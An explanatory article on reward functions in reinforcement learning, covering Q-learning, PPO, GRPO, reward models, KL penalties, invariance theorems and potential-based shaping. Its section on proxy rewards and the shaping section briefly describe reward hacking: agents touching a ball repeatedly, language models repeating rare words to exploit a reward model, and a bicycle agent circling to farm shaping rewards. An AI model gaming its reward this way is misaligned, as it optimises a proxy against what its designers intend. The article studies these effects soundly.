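# When two reward functions induce the same preferences but train differently

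## Rewards, policies and how a learner uses them

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number in response, and adjusts its behaviour to collect larger numbers later. The reward function is the rule that supplies these numbers. It ranks behaviours by how much reward they collect, and the learning algorithm also uses its numbers to compute every adjustment.

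Two reward functions can rank courses of events identically and still assign them very different numbers. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that no amount of preference data can distinguish rewards that induce the same preferences. However, a learning algorithm often behaves differently depending on which of the two rewards it is given. The reason is easier to see with some basic vocabulary and a rough idea of how common algorithms use a reward.

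### A world of five cells

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses an example small enough to solve by hand, in which an agent (the system that learns) moves through a column of five cells. The middle three cells are, from the top, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and from each of them the agent can move one cell up or down. Entering the top or bottom cell ends the episode. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0.

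The *state* is the cell where the agent stands, and the *action* is the move it makes. A *transition* consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. Skalse and colleagues assign a reward R(s, a, s′) to each transition, so the reward can depend on where the agent lands as well as on what it did. A *trajectory* is a chain of transitions. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always move down" and "toss a coin in every cell" are both policies.

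The *return* of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight a reward loses for each step of delay. Take γ = 0.9. An agent that starts in s₁ and walks straight down receives 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.81. If it goes down, back up, and then down three times, the same payment arrives on the fifth step and the return falls to about 0.66.

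Three further quantities describe how good a situation is under a given policy. The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. The *advantage* is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), or how much better the action is than what the policy would have achieved on average from the same state. For "always move down", which is the best policy here, the numbers are these:

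| State | V | Q of moving up | Q of moving down | Advantage of moving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| s₂ | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 | −0.17 |
| s₃ | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | −0.19 |

A wrong move in s₁ ends the episode with nothing. A wrong move lower down costs only a delay, and the advantages reflect that.

A reward function produces two rankings. The *trajectory ordering* ranks single courses of events by their return, and the *policy ordering* ranks policies by their expected return in a given environment. From s₁ the coin-tossing policy has an expected return of about 0.17, so it ranks well below "always move down". If the bottom cell gives a reward of 10 instead of 1, every return grows tenfold and neither ordering changes, but whether learning changes depends on the algorithm.

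### From rewards to updates

Value-based methods learn the Q-function and then act on it. The standard example is Q-learning, which in its simplest form keeps a table with one entry for each state and action. After each transition it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here η is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which combines the reward just received with the highest current estimate for the next state.

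Murphy runs this rule on the five cells with η = 1 and a table full of zeros. In the first episode the agent wanders, and only its last move, down from s₃ into the bottom cell, changes the table, setting the entry for that move to 1. In the second episode the agent walks straight down, and the entry for moving down from s₂ rises to 0.9. The entry for moving down from s₁ stays at zero until the third episode, when it becomes 0.81. So for two episodes the table holds no information about which way to go from s₁, although the reward function determined the best direction from the start. The delay occurs because the reward comes at the end of the path, and this form of the algorithm needs repeated visits to update the entries for earlier states.

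The agent must also try actions that do not currently look best, or it may never find out that one of them is better. Murphy compares two exploration rules for a choice between two actions. Under ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1, the agent takes the action with the higher estimate 95% of the time, whether the estimates are 9 and 1 or 5.1 and 4.9. Boltzmann exploration picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of the estimate divided by a "temperature". At temperature 1, the agent takes the better-looking action almost always when the estimates are 9 and 1, but only 55% of the time when they are 5.1 and 4.9. ε-greedy exploration depends only on the order of the estimates, while Boltzmann exploration depends on the gap between them, so an agent that uses Boltzmann exploration will explore much less if someone multiplies all the rewards by ten and leaves the temperature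 unchanged.

Policy-gradient methods skip the table and adjust the policy directly. The policy is usually a neural network with parameters θ, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the whole family to one shape of update:

Δθ ∝ Ψ ∇ log π(a | s)

The first factor, Ψ, is a number that scores how good the sampled action was. The second is the direction in parameter space that makes that action more likely. A positive Ψ makes the action more likely, a negative Ψ makes it less likely, and the magnitude of Ψ scales the update. The algorithms differ mainly in how they compute Ψ from rewards.

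REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm considered here, scores each sampled action by its return minus a *baseline*, a number that may depend on the state but not on the action. Subtracting the baseline changes the noise in the updates but not their average, because the action probabilities must sum to one and equal pushes on all actions therefore cancel out. Suppose two actions have returns of 101 and 100. Without a baseline, the update pushes hard towards whichever action the agent sampled, and the difference of 1 emerges only after many samples. With a baseline of 100.5, the scores are +0.5 and −0.5, so each sample pushes the policy towards the better action.

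Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from a *critic*, a second network that learns to predict the return from each state. Ψ is then an estimate of the advantage, which is roughly the return received minus the return the critic predicted. PPO also limits how much it learns from one batch of data. It computes the ratio of the new probability of each sampled action to the old one, and the action stops contributing to the gradient once that ratio has moved more than a small margin ε from 1 in the desired direction. This ε is unrelated to the one used for exploration.

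Training a critic as large as the policy is expensive. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without one. For each prompt it samples a group of responses from the language model and compares them with one another. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the advantage of response i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

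and GRPO then applies PPO's clipping. If one of four responses to a maths problem is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the rest get −0.58 each. Pay 10 for a correct answer and these figures stay exactly the same, whereas REINFORCE with an average-reward baseline would take steps ten times as large.

When two of four responses are correct, however, each correct one gets an advantage of only 1. Lambert notes that the division thus makes GRPO give extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. Some researchers have proposed dropping the division for that reason, but doing so weakens the signal from hard problems that the model solves only occasionally.

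### Rewards fitted to comparisons

The usual setup for a language model is simpler than the five cells. The prompt is the state, the complete response is a single action, and there is normally no discounting. The reward is the difficult part, because nobody can write down a formula for how helpful an answer is. Developers therefore train a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score.

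The training data are comparisons: a person, or another AI system, looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry formula connects these choices to scores. It takes the probability that a judge prefers response i to response j to be

P(i over j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Developers fit the model by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs, which widens the lead of the chosen response wherever the current lead is too small to explain the choices.

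As Lambert points out, this formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The constant could also differ from prompt to prompt, since each comparison concerns a single prompt. Doubling the scores, however, turns a predicted 73% into 88%. When judges sometimes disagree, their choices therefore reflect the size of the gaps between scores as well as the order. When they always agree, a wider gap always fits slightly better, so the gap the reward model learns depends partly on when its training stopped.

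Most developers who train against a reward model add a *KL penalty*. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the penalty charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence, and Lambert derives the policy that does this best:

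π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Suppose the reference model produces two responses equally often, their scores are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The best policy then gives the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. If both scores are multiplied by ten, it gives that response more than 99.99% of the time, even though β and the order of the responses haven't changed. Lambert adds that many developers of reasoning models, who train on checkable answers, now leave the penalty out.

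The penalty is there because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the *true reward*, which captures what the designers want. The reward that training maximises is called the *proxy reward*. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward. Murphy's example is a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Lambert mentions language models that repeat rare words because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores.

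### What "trains differently" can mean

Two reward functions can rank behaviours identically and still produce different training runs, because each update depends on the size of the rewards, their sign after the algorithm subtracts its baseline, and when they arrive. The differences between runs fall into three kinds that are easy to confuse.

One is speed: how much experience the learner needs to reach a given level of performance. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) contrast a reward that pays only when the agent reaches its goal with one that charges the agent at every step for its distance from the goal. They call the goal-only reward extremely sparse and inefficient for learning, since the agent gets no signal on the way. (The two need not rank every pair of policies alike, so this is evidence about the timing of rewards more than about shared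 rankings.)

Two reward functions with the same optimal policies may differ only in how quickly an agent learns from them. Tabular Q-learning provably converges to the optimal Q-function if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Under those conditions, both rewards eventually lead to equally good behaviour, even if one takes longer.

Those conditions rarely hold in large systems, so the policy a learner has when training stops needs separate attention. Murphy notes that Q-learning may diverge once a neural network replaces the table, and that policy-gradient methods are guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. If training ends after a fixed number of steps, a slower learner ends up with a worse policy. With a KL penalty, changing the size of the rewards also changes the optimal policy, as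 in the example of the two responses, so even unlimited training would not lead the two runs to the same policy.

The third difference is the amount of reward hacking, and measuring it requires another reward to treat as the true one. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of human preferences in half, trained one reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against the first while tracking its score on the second. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. This divergence is a warning sign of reward hacking, even though the second model is only a proxy for what people want.

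A proxy reward that trains the policy faster also brings it sooner to the point where further gains in proxy reward are worthless or harmful. A slower proxy with the same ranking may look safer only because training ended before the policy reached that point.

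## Which changes to a reward preserve which preferences

So far, "the same ranking" has referred to both the trajectory ordering and the policy ordering, but two rewards can share either one without sharing the other. Rewards can also be compared by their lottery orderings and their sets of optimal policies. A *lottery* assigns a probability to each of several trajectories, and the *lottery ordering* ranks lotteries by expected return. The *set of optimal policies* contains only the policies ranked highest in the policy ordering.

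The lottery ordering determines the other three. A single trajectory is a lottery with one certain outcome, so two rewards that rank lotteries the same way also rank trajectories the same way. In a given environment, every policy produces a lottery over trajectories, so the two rewards also rank policies the same way and therefore have the same optimal policies. Apart from these cases, a match on one of the four does not guarantee a match on another in every environment.

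### A gamble and a sure thing

In this example, an agent makes one choice and then stops. The safe action returns 1, and the risky action returns 0 or 3 with equal probability. The table shows these returns under the original reward and after two changes to it.

| Reward | Risky, unlucky | Safe | Risky, lucky | Expected return of the risky action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
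| Square root of the original | 0 | 1 | 1.73 | 0.87 |
| Redistributed | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The square root preserves the trajectory ordering, with the lucky outcome still the best and the unlucky one still the worst. But the risky action has a higher expected return than the safe one before the change (1.5 against 1) and a lower one after it (0.87 against 1), so the optimal policy switches from the risky action to the safe one. This happens because expected return depends on the gaps between outcomes, and the square root shrinks the upper gap from 2 to 0.73 while leaving the lower gap at 1.

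In a deterministic environment, the square root would not change the optimal policy, because the agent could pick the best trajectory. The rest of the policy ordering would still change, because a policy can itself be random, for example by tossing a coin to choose between the worst trajectory and the best one.

The last row of the table has the opposite effect. The risky action now pays 1.5 whatever happens, which is what it paid on average before, so every policy keeps its expected return. The trajectory ordering does not survive, because the unlucky trajectory used to rank below the safe one and now ranks above it. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change *S′-redistribution*. It covers any change from R₁ to R₂ that satisfies

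E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)] for every state s and action a

where the expectation is over the next state S′. Payments of 10 and −7 would do as well as 1.5 and 1.5. Transitions that never occur have no weight in the average, so their rewards can take any value at all. If a reward depends only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute, and this whole class of changes disappears.

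S′-redistribution can affect learning considerably. Suppose the agent uses tabular Q-learning with a learning rate of 1, as in the five cells. Under the original reward, the entry for the risky action jumps between 3 and 0 depending on the latest outcome, so it is below the entry for the safe action about half the time. Under the redistributed reward, the entry reaches 1.5 on the first try and stays there. A smaller learning rate would average out the noise in the original reward but would need more episodes.

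### Longer trajectories leave less room

The square root preserved the trajectory ordering only because each trajectory contained a single reward. Suppose instead that the agent collects a reward of 0, 1 or 3 at every step, with γ = 0.9. One reward of 3 followed by zeros gives a return of 3, which beats three rewards of 1 followed by zeros (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71). After the square root, the first return falls to 1.73 while the second stays at 2.71, so the order of the two trajectories reverses.

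Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version of this. If γ is at least 0.5 and two rewards order every conceivable sequence of states and actions the same way, then the return under one is a positive affine transformation of the return under the other, which means multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. So unless a reward is trivial, no reward function has returns equal to the square root of its returns. The result may also hold for smaller γ, but in practice γ is usually 0.9 or more.

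"Every conceivable sequence" is a strong condition, because most sequences are impossible in most environments. Skalse and Abate point out an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state and nothing more happens after the agent reaches the end of a branch. In these environments, rewards can be chosen to transform the old returns in any way. They consider this exception less relevant because a designer would need to know the tree in detail and the new reward would produce different behaviour elsewhere.

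That may be right for a robot, but it is less convincing for a language model. Since a complete response counts as a single action, the environment is a very shallow tree. Taking the square root of a reward model's scores requires no knowledge of the environment and keeps the responses to each prompt in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues show that the reward changes that preserve a ranking of trajectory *fragments*, which may have any length including zero, vary widely between environments. One of their examples has a single state with two actions, which pay 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice gives the same return as taking the second action once. Any change that preserves this tie must preserve the ratio of the two rewards, so only multiplying both by a positive number preserves the ranking. In another example, a single positive reward is followed by zeros forever, and any monotone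 transformation that keeps zero at zero preserves the ranking. In every other environment, the allowed changes fall between these two cases, apart from changes to the rewards of impossible transitions, which are unrestricted.

They prove only that certain changes to the reward, such as multiplying it by a positive number, preserve preferences over whole trajectories that begin in a start state. The full set of such changes is still an open question.

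### Why noisy choices reveal more

A judge who always picks the trajectory with the higher return gives identical answers before and after the square root in the one-choice example. A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry formula picks the return of 3 over the return of 1 in 88% of cases under the original reward, but picks 1.73 over 1 in about 68% of cases after the square root. Because this judge makes more mistakes as the gap between returns narrows, anyone who counts the choices over enough repetitions can tell the two rewards apart.

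Skalse and colleagues work out exactly how much such choices reveal if the data are unlimited. When the judge compares fragments, the choices determine the reward of every possible transition. The derivation needs only one comparison, between a single transition and an empty fragment, whose return is zero. If the judge prefers the transition with probability P, then

R(s, a, s′) = T · log( P / (1 − P) )

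where T is the temperature of the judge's choices.

Comparisons of whole trajectories reveal slightly less about the reward. They do not determine the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach, or rule out some *potential-based shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward for some function Φ of the state. These additions cancel along a trajectory and lower its return by Φ(s₀), the potential of its start state, as the next section explains. If Φ equals k in every start state, all returns fall by k and no comparison changes. Skalse and colleagues call this *k-initial* shaping.

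The same thing happens when the data are actions. A *Boltzmann-rational* policy applies the rule of Boltzmann exploration to the optimal advantages. At temperature 1, it moves down from the top cell s₁ of the five-cell world 69% of the time. The log odds, log(0.69/0.31), recover the difference of 0.81 between the two actions' advantages. If the reward is multiplied by ten, the policy moves down 99.97% of the time. An optimal policy moves down every time with either reward, so the size of the difference can't be inferred from its actions.

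Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution. These transformations do not include scaling the reward. The same result holds for *maximum causal entropy* policies, which maximise the return plus a bonus for randomness.

These results depend heavily on the form of the noise. If a judge errs in one comparison out of ten regardless of the gap in reward, we can learn only the order of the rewards from their choices. If the temperature is unknown, so is the scale of the rewards, because the choices depend only on the ratio of reward to temperature. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people are rarely Boltzmann-rational and that real datasets are finite. The order of a reward model's scores is therefore more reliable than the gaps between them, although training uses both.

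### From gambles to utilities

Gambles can reveal the gaps even without noise. Under the original reward, a sure return of 1 is as good as a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise. After the square root, that probability has to rise to 0.58. This break-even probability measures how far the sure return lies along the range from the worst outcome to the best.

This is the idea behind a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain consistency axioms, the person acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The preferences determine that function up to a positive affine transformation. Skalse and colleagues apply the theorem with trajectories as the outcomes and the return as the utility.

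They then translate the result from returns into rewards, since the designer of a learning system controls the rewards. Multiplying all returns by a positive number corresponds to multiplying all rewards by that number. Adding a constant to all returns corresponds to k-initial shaping, which takes a little more work to show. Suppose that two rewards give returns that differ by the same constant on every trajectory from a start state, and fix one path to a reachable state. That path contributes a fixed amount under each reward, so the difference between the two returns from that state onwards is the same for every continuation. This difference depends only on the state, so it can serve as the potential Φ.

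Two rewards order lotteries the same way exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, k-initial shaping and changes to unreachable transitions. S′-redistribution can change this ordering because a lottery can assign probability 1 to the lucky outcome of the risky action, which no policy can do.

### Changes that keep the policy ordering

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on measuring the distance between rewards, states that two rewards order policies the same way in an environment if and only if they differ by some combination of potential-based shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution.

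The list is short because a change to the reward that preserves the ranking of policies can only apply a positive affine transformation to their expected returns, not any other monotone transformation. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, in which the weight of each transition reflects how often the policy makes it, discounted for delay. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use these weights, called the policy's *occupancy measure*, throughout their proofs. Because policies can randomise, any blend of two achievable sets of weights is also achievable. Some policies are therefore equivalent to gambles between others, so the ranking fixes the relative sizes of the gaps in expected return, just as preferences between lotteries fix the relative sizes of gaps in utility. Scaling the reward multiplies every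 expected return by the same factor, while shaping and redistribution account for every change that shifts them all by the same amount.

Shaping doesn't have to be k-initial to preserve the ordering of policies. Suppose an episode can begin in state A or state B, and that one trajectory from A has a return of 2 and one from B a return of 1. Shaping with Φ(A) = 5 and Φ(B) = 0 changes these returns to −3 and 1, which reverses their order. But the policy doesn't affect where an episode starts, so shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount and leaves the policies in the same order.

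The characterisation doesn't involve the probabilities of the start states. Skalse and Abate note that, as a result, two rewards that agree on the policy ordering for one distribution of start states agree for all of them, provided that the agent can reach every state. The transition probabilities do matter, because S′-redistribution depends on them, and a later section covers what happens when they change.

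Skalse and colleagues show that shaping and S′-redistribution leave every action's advantage unchanged under any policy, and that scaling multiplies all advantages by one number. Two rewards with the same policy ordering therefore have proportional advantages. A policy-gradient method using exact advantages would move the policy in the same direction under both rewards, with step sizes differing by a constant factor. Rewards with the same policy ordering train differently in practice because real learners estimate advantages from samples, start from an untrained critic and explore at a fixed temperature.

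### Changes that keep only the best policies

If only the optimal policies have to stay the same, far more changes are possible. Skalse and colleagues call R₂ an *optimality-preserving transformation* of R₁ if there is some function Ψ of the state for which

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

holds for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under R₁. Here Ψ plays the part of a new value function. The designer may choose any value for each state, and then has to set the rewards so that the old optimal actions exactly achieve those values and all other actions fall short. How far they fall short is up to the designer. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same set of optimal policies if and only if they differ by such a transformation.

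This result depends on knowing the whole set of optimal policies. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any single optimal policy an observer might see. The observer can rule it out only by also knowing that the actions the policy avoids are worse.

In the five cells, the simplest choice is Ψ = 0 everywhere. Moving down must then pay exactly 0, and moving up can pay any negative number, say −1. "Always move down" remains the only optimal policy, but the policies below it change places:

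| Policy, starting from s₁ | Expected return, original reward | Expected return, new reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move down | 0.81 | 0 |
| Toss a coin in every cell | 0.17 | −1.22 |
| Always move up | 0 | −1 |

Under the original reward, coin-tossing is better than moving up because it sometimes reaches the bottom cell. Under the new reward, moving up is better because it exits through the top at once with a return of −1, while coin-tossing has a lower return on average.

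The new reward is also much easier to learn from. Under the original reward, Q-learning needed three episodes to find the way down from s₁. Under the new one, with the same settings, the Q-table reaches its final values after a single upward move from each cell. A designer might well accept a different ranking of the bad policies to get that speed, as long as training reaches the optimum.

In complex environments, a learner often doesn't find an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues remark that practical algorithms frequently can't guarantee a globally optimal policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the entire policy ordering. Skalse and Abate make the stronger claim that only the right policy ordering robustly ensures the right preferences among the suboptimal policies a learner might actually produce. The table gives a small example of the risk. A learner that could manage only one of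 the two lower policies would score higher under the new reward by giving up on the goal.

Skalse and Abate prove that every environment larger than one state with two actions has pairs of reward functions with the same optimal policies but different policy orderings. They expect the orderings to be very different in some cases.

### Preferences that no reward produces

Asking for the whole policy ordering assumes that some reward function produces the ordering the designer wants. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that there may be no such *Markov* reward, meaning one that depends only on the current transition. In one example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, and all four directions are equally acceptable. No Markov reward on the grid positions makes these four policies better than all the others.

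A smaller example shows why. Suppose the agent passes through two states in turn, chooses action 1 or 2 in each, and should use each action exactly once. The return is the reward for the first choice plus the reward for the second, so the returns of the two acceptable policies, 1-2 and 2-1, add up to the same total as the returns of the two unacceptable ones, 1-1 and 2-2. If the acceptable policies tie for the best return, the unacceptable ones must tie with them.

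Abel and colleagues found such cases among randomly drawn sets of acceptable policies. In small environments, they drew 200 sets for each setting and tested whether any reward made exactly the policies in a set optimal. In nearly all settings, some sets had no such reward. They also give algorithms that find a suitable reward in polynomial time when one exists and report failure when none does.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains, in discussing these counterexamples, that the limits apply to rewards defined on the environment's own states. If the grid's state also recorded the direction of the first move, a reward function could reward the agent for repeating it.

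### The changes side by side

Skalse and colleagues arrange rewards, Q-functions, policies and comparisons in a lattice, ordered by how much ambiguity each leaves about the reward. The main rule is that anything computed from an object leaves at least as much ambiguity as the object does. For example, a Boltzmann-rational policy is computed from the optimal Q-function, so any change to the reward that preserves the Q-function also preserves the policy.

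We can use the lattice to test whether data are good enough for a purpose. They are if every change to the reward that leaves the data the same is harmless for that purpose. In a fixed environment, exact returns, Boltzmann-noisy comparisons and Boltzmann-rational policies all pass the test for finding an optimal policy. Noiseless comparisons can fail it, for the reason the gamble illustrated.

Some objects in the lattice are not comparable. For example, Q-values reveal shaping but not S′-redistribution, while returns reveal S′-redistribution but not all shaping. A reward learner with access to both can therefore narrow down the reward further than with either alone.

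The table shows which changes preserve each of the four orderings. "Not in general" means that the change alters the ordering in some environments but may preserve it in others.

| Change to the reward | Trajectory ordering | Lottery ordering | Policy ordering | Optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a positive number | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Shaping, with equal potential in all start states | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
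| Shaping, with any potential | Kept among trajectories with the same start state | Kept among lotteries with the same start state | Kept | Kept |
| S′-redistribution | Not in general | Not in general | Kept | Kept |
| Monotone transformation of rewards that keeps zero at zero | Not in general | Not in general | Not in general | Not in general |
| Optimality-preserving transformation | Not in general | Not in general | Not in general | Kept |
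| Any change to unreachable transitions | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept in the states that the agent can reach |

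## Potential-based shaping: the guarantee and its effect on learning

Designers often add rewards to speed up training, and sometimes the agent learns to collect the added rewards instead of doing the task. In a well-known example from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The agent earned a reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and was not penalised on the rest.

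Klassen reduces the problem to a line of states with no discounting, where every move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The agent gains 1 from every such pair of steps and can repeat the pair forever. If the designer instead assigns the states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and adds the change in potential to each reward, a step forward still adds 3, but a step back subtracts 3. The pair of steps then gives a total of −2, the same as with no bonus.

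### Why the added rewards cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. Take any bounded function Φ of the state and add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward of every transition. The optimal policies stay the same, however poorly Φ reflects the task.

The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards along a trajectory. Over N steps, their discounted sum is

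[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each intermediate state appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. The two terms have the same discount, so they cancel. If the trajectory never ends and γ is below 1, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). No action can affect −Φ(s₀), because the agent is already in s₀ when it first acts.

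The same sum can start from any state, so shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by Φ(s). The order of the actions and the gaps between them stay the same. Klassen points out that the shift is the same for every policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is just as close to optimal under the original one.

The theorem guarantees only that an agent can't raise its total return by looping to collect shaping rewards. Transitions within a loop can still have positive shaping rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects the common claim that loops generate no shaping reward.

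### What the converse covers

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential-based shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment. Any other added reward makes a suboptimal policy look best in some environment.

An added reward that doesn't come from a potential can still be harmless in the designer's particular environment. For example, no potential produces a reward of −1 for every upward move in the five-cell world, but adding this penalty is harmless there because moving up was already a mistake. If the reward of 1 is moved from the bottom cell to the top cell, the same penalty changes the optimal policy. Without the penalty, the agent should walk up twice from the middle cell, for a return of 0.9. With it, that walk returns −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, while walking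 out through the bottom returns 0.

The converse is therefore compatible with the other safe changes in the previous section. S′-redistribution preserves the policy ordering, but the designer must know the transition probabilities to apply it. An optimality-preserving transformation requires knowing which actions are optimal. Potential-based shaping requires neither, so it is useful to someone who hasn't solved the task yet.

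### A perfect potential on a short chain

Since any potential preserves the optimal policies, the choice of potential matters only for learning. Consider a chain of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and a goal. In each state the agent can step right or stay put, reaching the goal pays 1 and ends the episode, and γ = 0.9. The optimal values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Using them as the potential, with 0 at the goal, gives these rewards:

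| Move | Original reward | Added reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ to s₁ | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0 |
| s₁ to s₂ | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| s₂ to the goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Stay at s₀ | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081 | −0.081 |
| Stay at s₁ | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Stay at s₂ | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 | −0.1 |

Every correct step gets a reward of 0 and every delay gets a negative reward, so a learner that maximizes only the next reward would act optimally. The shaped rewards equal the advantages of the actions under the optimal policy, so the agent immediately receives information it would otherwise have to infer from a distant reward.

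The previous section described another reward for the five cells that also made learning fast but reversed the order of the two worse policies. Shaping with the optimal values keeps the original order, giving "always move down" a return of 0, coin-tossing −0.64 and "always move up" −0.81.

Designers don't know the optimal values before solving the task, so they approximate them. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues did this on a square grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners and a reward of −1 per step. Each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated that the agent makes about 0.8 steps of progress per move, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A cell eight moves away gets a potential of −10. They also tried half of this potential, which is still roughly proportional to the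 optimal values but too small in magnitude.

In a second grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. A rough potential there needed only the number n of subgoals reached so far and an estimate t of the steps to the goal:

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

The potential rises from −0.9t at the start to −0.5t after two flags. Ng and colleagues compared this potential with a finer estimate and with no shaping. Klassen concludes that thinking in terms of potentials can help designers find useful shaping rewards.

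### Shaping as a head start

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two tabular Q-learning agents. One starts with a table Q₀ and receives shaping rewards in addition to the original rewards. The other receives only the original rewards, but its table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). The paper proves that if both agents go through the same experiences, every update changes their tables by the same amount.

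The proof is by induction. Before any learning, neither table has changed. Suppose the accumulated changes ΔQ are still equal when the next transition arrives. The shaped agent's error term is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + ΔQ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − ΔQ(s, a)

The unshaped agent has no shaping terms in its reward, but its table entries for s′ and s contain Φ(s′) and Φ(s). Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, it comes out of the maximum as γΦ(s′). The error term is therefore the same as the shaped agent's, so the next update is the same too.

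The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. An agent that chooses actions by the differences between a state's table entries, as in ε-greedy and Boltzmann exploration, will therefore behave identically in both cases. Wiewiora adds that the result extends to related methods such as Sarsa, which updates towards the value of the action the agent takes next.

In the chain, shaping with the optimal values has the same effect as writing 0.81, 0.9 and 1 into the table before training. The entries for stepping right are correct from the start. With a learning rate of 1, the entry for staying at s₁ falls from 0.9 to 0.81 after one try. Without shaping, the table starts at zero and the agent has no information about s₀ until updates have carried the reward's value back from the goal, which took three episodes in the five-cell example.

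Shaping thus changes the learning speed by changing the agent's starting values. It can save the agent the experience needed to get from its old starting table to the new one. As the table converges, the starting values lose their influence, which also explains why the final policy doesn't change.

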